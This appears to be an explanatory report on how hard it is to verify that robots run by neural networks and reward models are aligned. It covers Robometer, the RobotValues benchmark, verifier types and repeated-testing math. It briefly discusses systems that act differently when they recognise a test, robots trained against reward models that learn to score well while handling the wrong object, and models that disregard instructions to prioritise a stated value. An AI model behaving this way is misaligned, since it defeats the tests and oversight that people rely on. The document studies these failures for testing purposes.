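*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) examines how hard it is to compute an answer. It cites a 2017 proof that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no method is fast in every case unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. For one class of transformers, the type of network behind language models, a 2026 proof puts the problem in a still harder category, where the memory needed can grow exponentially. In 2021, the easiest case was a tester who could read the robot's weights and needed only arithmetic, because those weights multiplied a short list of features. But a tester who can read every number in a neural reward function may still be unable to work out whether it ever rates passing close to a bystander above a short detour. Both proofs concern the worst case, so a particular network may be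 easy to check, and the paper accepts that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions.

The tests also assume that a robot acts the same way during the test as it will afterwards. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) examines systems that can tell when someone is evaluating them. It concludes that a finite test of behaviour can reveal violations, but its results may fit several hidden objectives equally well. Suppose a robot uses one set of weights when it recognises a test and another the rest of the time. Every row of the exact test then measures the first set, and adding rows or environments does not constrain the second unless the robot mistakes some of them for ordinary use.

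## Testing robots run by large pretrained models

The 2021 test assumes that a robot has a reward function, and it works best when that function is a weighted sum of a few named features. Many robots in 2026 have no such list of features. A vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text, uses images of the room to choose the next task. A vision-language-action model then turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. Engineers usually train this second network to imitate demonstrations, so it may have no reward function. If they later improve it with rewards, those rewards often come from a third network that scores video of the robot.

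A tester can download many of these networks and read every weight. In 2021 that access made testing easy, but it no longer does, because these networks have billions of weights and no list of features.

Some objectives are still readable. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents write a program for each task that checks whether the robot succeeded, using a few minutes of recorded successes and failures. The check for putting a pin in a hole uses visual alignment, the height of the robot's hand and an estimate of force. A tester can read the program and see what it leaves out. The agents then improved the robot's policy against the check until the robot succeeded 99% of the time, with up to eight retries allowed. But the policy can be a neural network, so the program shows what the agents trained the robot to do, not necessarily what it learned.

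### How a reward model learns to score video

Robometer is a reward model for robot arms. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built it by training an open vision-language model with 4 billion parameters on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. Given an instruction and eight frames of video, it estimates for each frame how far the task has progressed, from 0 to 1, and whether it is complete. Given two videos, it also estimates which one shows the task done better.

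The progress labels come from the clock. In a successful demonstration with T frames, frame t gets the label

$$p_t = \frac{t}{T}$$

so the frame halfway through counts as 0.5 whatever the arm is doing. This needs no human labelling, but a coffee cup passing close to a laptop earns the same progress as one that keeps its distance.

In most of the earlier methods, people supplied the preferences. Here a program generates the comparisons from labels that the recordings already have, in three ways:

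- **Different results.** Of two attempts at the same task, it prefers the successful or more complete one.
- **Different tasks.** It prefers the video that matches the instruction and gives the other one zero progress.
- **Rewinding.** It plays part of a successful recording backwards and prefers the forward version.

Human judgement affects the training only through the labels, such as the partial-success scores that people gave robots in one of the datasets. The training doesn't compare two fully successful attempts at the same task, so it doesn't distinguish the wide route around the laptop from the close one unless someone has marked the close one as worse.

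A common way to learn from comparisons is to give each video its own score and apply the noisily rational formula. Robometer instead examines both videos together. In a comparison of the two designs on held-out recordings, examining videos together raised the rank correlation between the model's scores and the true order from 0.33 to 0.64. The drawback for a tester is that a network that examines pairs could rank A above B, B above C and C above A, whereas separate scores always form a consistent ranking. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 such methods, lists these cycles among the things to check.

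The held-out recordings came from three institutions and six sets of equipment. For each set, the researchers drew 500 pairs of each kind. They compared Robometer with a general-purpose model that saw only the last frame of each video.

| Pairs of videos | Robometer correct | General-purpose model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, different quality | 82.5% | 55.5% |
| Different tasks | 97.6% | 65.1% |

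Robometer is much better at recognising which task a robot is doing than at judging how well the robot is doing it. A model with 82.5% accuracy whose mistakes were independent would answer six questions in a row correctly only 32% of the time, so it would usually fail a test like the six-question one in the 2021 driving experiment. Allowing a few mistakes would weaken that test, because each question is there to exclude a different error.

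A reward model with this accuracy can still be useful for training. A real robot learning to put a bowl on a table improved from 20% to 85% success in about 45 minutes with Robometer's rewards. With another model, RoboReward, it reached 55%, because RoboReward often gave the highest score to unrelated actions such as picking up the wrong object.

### What reward models miss

The survey sorts reward models by the question that their output answers:

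| Family | Question |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Is the task done, or will it fail? |
| Absolute progress | How far along is it? |
| Relative | Which of these is better? |
| Temporal value | Which stage is it at, and how much time or reward is left? |
| Hybrid | Several of these at once |

Only the relative models, and hybrids such as Robometer that include a comparison, answer a preference query directly.

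Researchers often check a reward model by measuring whether its score rises steadily during successful videos. Liang, Lin and colleagues show that this is a poor check, because a program that ignores the video and outputs the elapsed time gets a perfect 1.000. Their own benchmark has 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks, with progress labels that go down when a robot undoes something it had achieved. It concentrates on cases where a robot makes the motions of a task without any effect, puts an object in the wrong place, loses progress, or works where the camera can't see the result.

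They tested 27 evaluators, including general-purpose models. The best three gave their highest final score to the most complete attempt in at least three quarters of cases, while a random choice would be right in fewer than half. Tracking a task's progress from second to second was much harder. Below, a rise is a moment when the task advances, and a fall is a moment when it goes backwards.

| Evaluator | Rises detected | Falls detected | Reported falls that were real |
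|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 87% | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward | 26% | 4% | 21% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown two frames at a time | 92% | 36% | 33% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown the whole video | 60% | 24% | 74% |

About nine in ten changes are increases, so a program that always answered "rising" would look accurate overall. In one recording, a robot putting books away knocks the whole shelf over. Five of nine evaluators lowered their score, but two ended with a higher score than before the accident. Misplaced objects were especially hard to catch. The specialised models detected at most half of the decreases that came after an object was put in the wrong place. None of the evaluators could report that the camera had missed the decisive moment.

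A robot can also get a high score for a badly executed task. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three reward models with people's rankings of real robot videos. The models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs correctly for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% for using tools (guessing would give 50%). In a separate example, a robot's instruction was to put a lid on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high rewards. The problem is worse for the person with the coffee cup, because their instruction may not mention the laptop.

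Tian and colleagues blame the training data, which consist mostly of successes. Showing one of the models real videos of failures brought its rankings closer to people's.

### RobotValues: choosing between values at home

The benchmarks above measure whether a robot did its task. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) examines which task a household robot would choose when the options serve different values. In the paper's example, water is on the hallway floor and a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. The robot could mop up the water, which puts safety first, or comfort her.

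Their benchmark, RobotValues, contains 8,707 such scenes and 59,612 possible actions, or about seven per scene. They made it almost entirely with AI models:

1. Take a real respondent's country, age, household and job from the World Values Survey, and add a room and a time of day.
2. Have a language model write a situation in which a robot must make a choice.
3. Generate 17 candidate actions, each starting from a different value, such as privacy or honesty.
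4. Write a first-person reaction to each action from everyone it affects, and use the reactions to label the value that the action puts first.
5. Generate a picture of the scene from the robot's point of view.

Another language model filtered the results at each stage, and one of the researchers spent about 30 hours looking through all the remaining pictures. Just over half of the original 16,000 scenes were kept.

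They tested ten vision-language models that roboticists use: Qwen3-VL-2B, two sizes of Cosmos-Reason2, Molmo2-8B, Molmo2-ER, RoboBrain2.0-7B, two sizes of InternVL3, InternVL3.5-8B and RLDX-1-VLM. Each model received the picture, a description of the situation and a list of possible actions, and chose what the robot should do next. It answered each question five times, with the actions in a different order each time.

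To summarise the choices, the researchers gave each kind of value a weight w, so that value i wins against value j with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j}$$

This is the noisily rational formula again, with log w as the reward. A value with three times the weight of another wins three comparisons out of four. Safety and accommodation (fitting in with what people are doing) had high weights for all the models. Privacy and the protection of sensitive information had low weights for most. The scenes have no correct answer, so these weights describe what the models tend to choose and don't show that the choices are wrong.

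The second task does have correct answers, because the researchers told each model which value to put first and then checked whether it chose an action labelled with that value. When the instruction agreed with the model's usual choice, the ten models were right 65% to 80% of the time. When it conflicted, they were right only 13.4% to 24.6% of the time. Their average was about 20%, roughly the same as picking at random, and six of the ten did worse than random.

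Misunderstanding explains only part of this. The researchers also asked the models which value each action served. Even when the models answered correctly, they followed a conflicting instruction only 16% to 29% of the time.

Training can largely correct the problem, at least on scenes of the same type. After fine-tuning on part of the benchmark, Qwen3-VL-2B improved from 18% to 78% on conflicting instructions in scenes it hadn't seen. The same training raised its accuracy only from 48% to 53.5% on a different set of questions about values that didn't involve robots.

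Han and colleagues left out general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and most of the models they tested are small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show how the strongest models of 2026 would behave. The correct answers also depend on a language model's labels, although two of the researchers checked about 100 of them and nearly always agreed with the automatic filter.

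### What people, rules and models can verify

*No Free Checker* calls anything that scores a robot's behaviour a "verifier" and groups about 150 verifiers by where their scores come from.

| Source | What the verdict can assert | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A person | success, progress, safety or preference, on any task | human time for every verdict |
| A written rule | a stated condition held, or will hold if the model of the robot's motion is right | writing the rule and measuring exact positions |
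| A trained model | much the same as a person, at every moment | little per verdict, but data to train it and check it |
| The robot's own network | the situation looks familiar or uncertain to the network | almost nothing |

Human judgments come closest to measuring the intended task, but people can disagree, and researchers rarely report how often human verdicts are wrong. The method in the last row needs the fewest resources but is the weakest, because a robot can make a familiar mistake without showing uncertainty.

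Rules give the strongest guarantees. Suppose someone wants the cup to stay at least 30 cm from the laptop. If d(t) is the distance at time t, a program can score a run by its margin:

$$\text{margin} = \min_t \, d(t) - 30 \text{ cm}$$

If a rule requires a distance of at least 30 cm from the laptop, a run whose closest approach is 40 cm has a margin of +10, and one whose closest approach is 25 cm has a margin of −5. Some methods go further and prove that no trajectory can break a rule, if the model of the robot's motion is accurate. But a rule covers only what somebody wrote down, so it suits explicit values. Checking this rule also requires the laptop's position, which a simulator provides exactly but a real robot has to estimate from its cameras.

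How accurate a verifier needs to be depends on how people use it. If it ranks finished runs or removes bad ones from a dataset, occasional errors mostly average out. If it supplies the reward for training, the robot searches for behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that scores well by mistake. *No Free Checker* proposes scoring the robot before and after training with both the verifier it trained on and a panel of others:

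$$\text{share of the gain that is real} = \frac{\text{gain according to the panel}}{\text{gain according to the training verifier}}$$

If the training verifier's average score rises by 0.30 and the panel's by 0.12, the panel confirms 40% of the improvement. The panel needs different weaknesses from the training verifier, or it will make the same mistakes.

A month later, *CriticHack* (2026) measured the problem in simulation. It trained robots against fixed reward models, including Robometer, and used the simulator's records to check what the robots did. Training could raise both the success rate and the rate at which robots handled the wrong object, for instance by opening the wrong drawer.

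### The 2021 assumptions, one by one

**A fixed reward.** A reward model scores video against an instruction, so it effectively has a different reward function for each instruction. A tester can keep the instruction the same, but changes that shouldn't matter are harder to deal with. For one model in the survey's benchmark, Jev 1.14, the verdicts it gave when it saw two frames at a time matched those it gave when it saw the whole sequence on only about two thirds of changes. With several cameras, choosing a different one as the main view could also reverse a verdict. A test result therefore applies to a particular prompt, camera arrangement and way of asking.

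The short action tests of 2021 depend on the robot choosing rationally, but a network that imitates demonstrations doesn't necessarily maximise anything. The planners in RobotValues were inconsistent even within a scene, and in some scenes their five answers to the same question ended in a tie.

**Shared features.** The tester can still list the features that matter to the person, but can't calculate the aligned reward polytope for a network that doesn't use them as inputs. The tester also can't drop a question when two others imply its answer, because that step relies on the reward being a weighted sum. Asking the network what matters doesn't replace the list, because the RobotValues models often identified the right value and then chose an action that served a different one.

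A model's test answers may not match the robot's later behaviour. In RobotValues, a model chooses from a written list, and no robot moves. In a real system, a second network would have to carry out the choice, and it could knock over a vase on the way to mop up the water. Further training can also change the behaviour. *No Free Checker* points out that an alarm calibrated on recorded runs keeps its stated error rate only while new runs come from the same source, and training the robot against that alarm changes the source. A tester would have to repeat the test after each round of training. Even then, as the previous section discussed, the system might behave differently when it recognises a test.

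### Which questions a tester can still ask

A tester can put a preference query to a reward model by giving it two videos. For the coffee cup, one video would show the wide route and the other the close one, with everything else as similar as possible. If Robometer ranks the wide route higher, that matches the person's preference for this pair. It doesn't establish what a robot trained on Robometer will do, because training may produce behaviour that neither video shows. A policy trained by imitation has no reward model to query, so the tester has to observe its actions.

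Action queries work with any of these systems. A planner can choose from a list, as in RobotValues, and a tester can put an arm in a real or simulated scene and watch what it does. If the tester doesn't assume the robot is rational, each answer is direct evidence only about that scene, so the tester has to sample scenes. As before, 299 correct answers in a row, now in scenes drawn at random, give 95% confidence that the robot goes wrong in fewer than 1% of scenes from the same source. This is much weaker than a proof of alignment, but it doesn't require features, a reward function or a rational robot. Someone still has to judge 299 runs, in scenes drawn from the kind of home where the robot will work.

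The tester can also ask the same question twice, adding an instruction the second time to keep away from the laptop. If the robot takes the route close to the laptop both times, the instruction had no effect. Most of the planners in RobotValues would often fail the equivalent test with written options. A robot that changes its route passes only for that wording and that table, and the person still has to think to mention the laptop.
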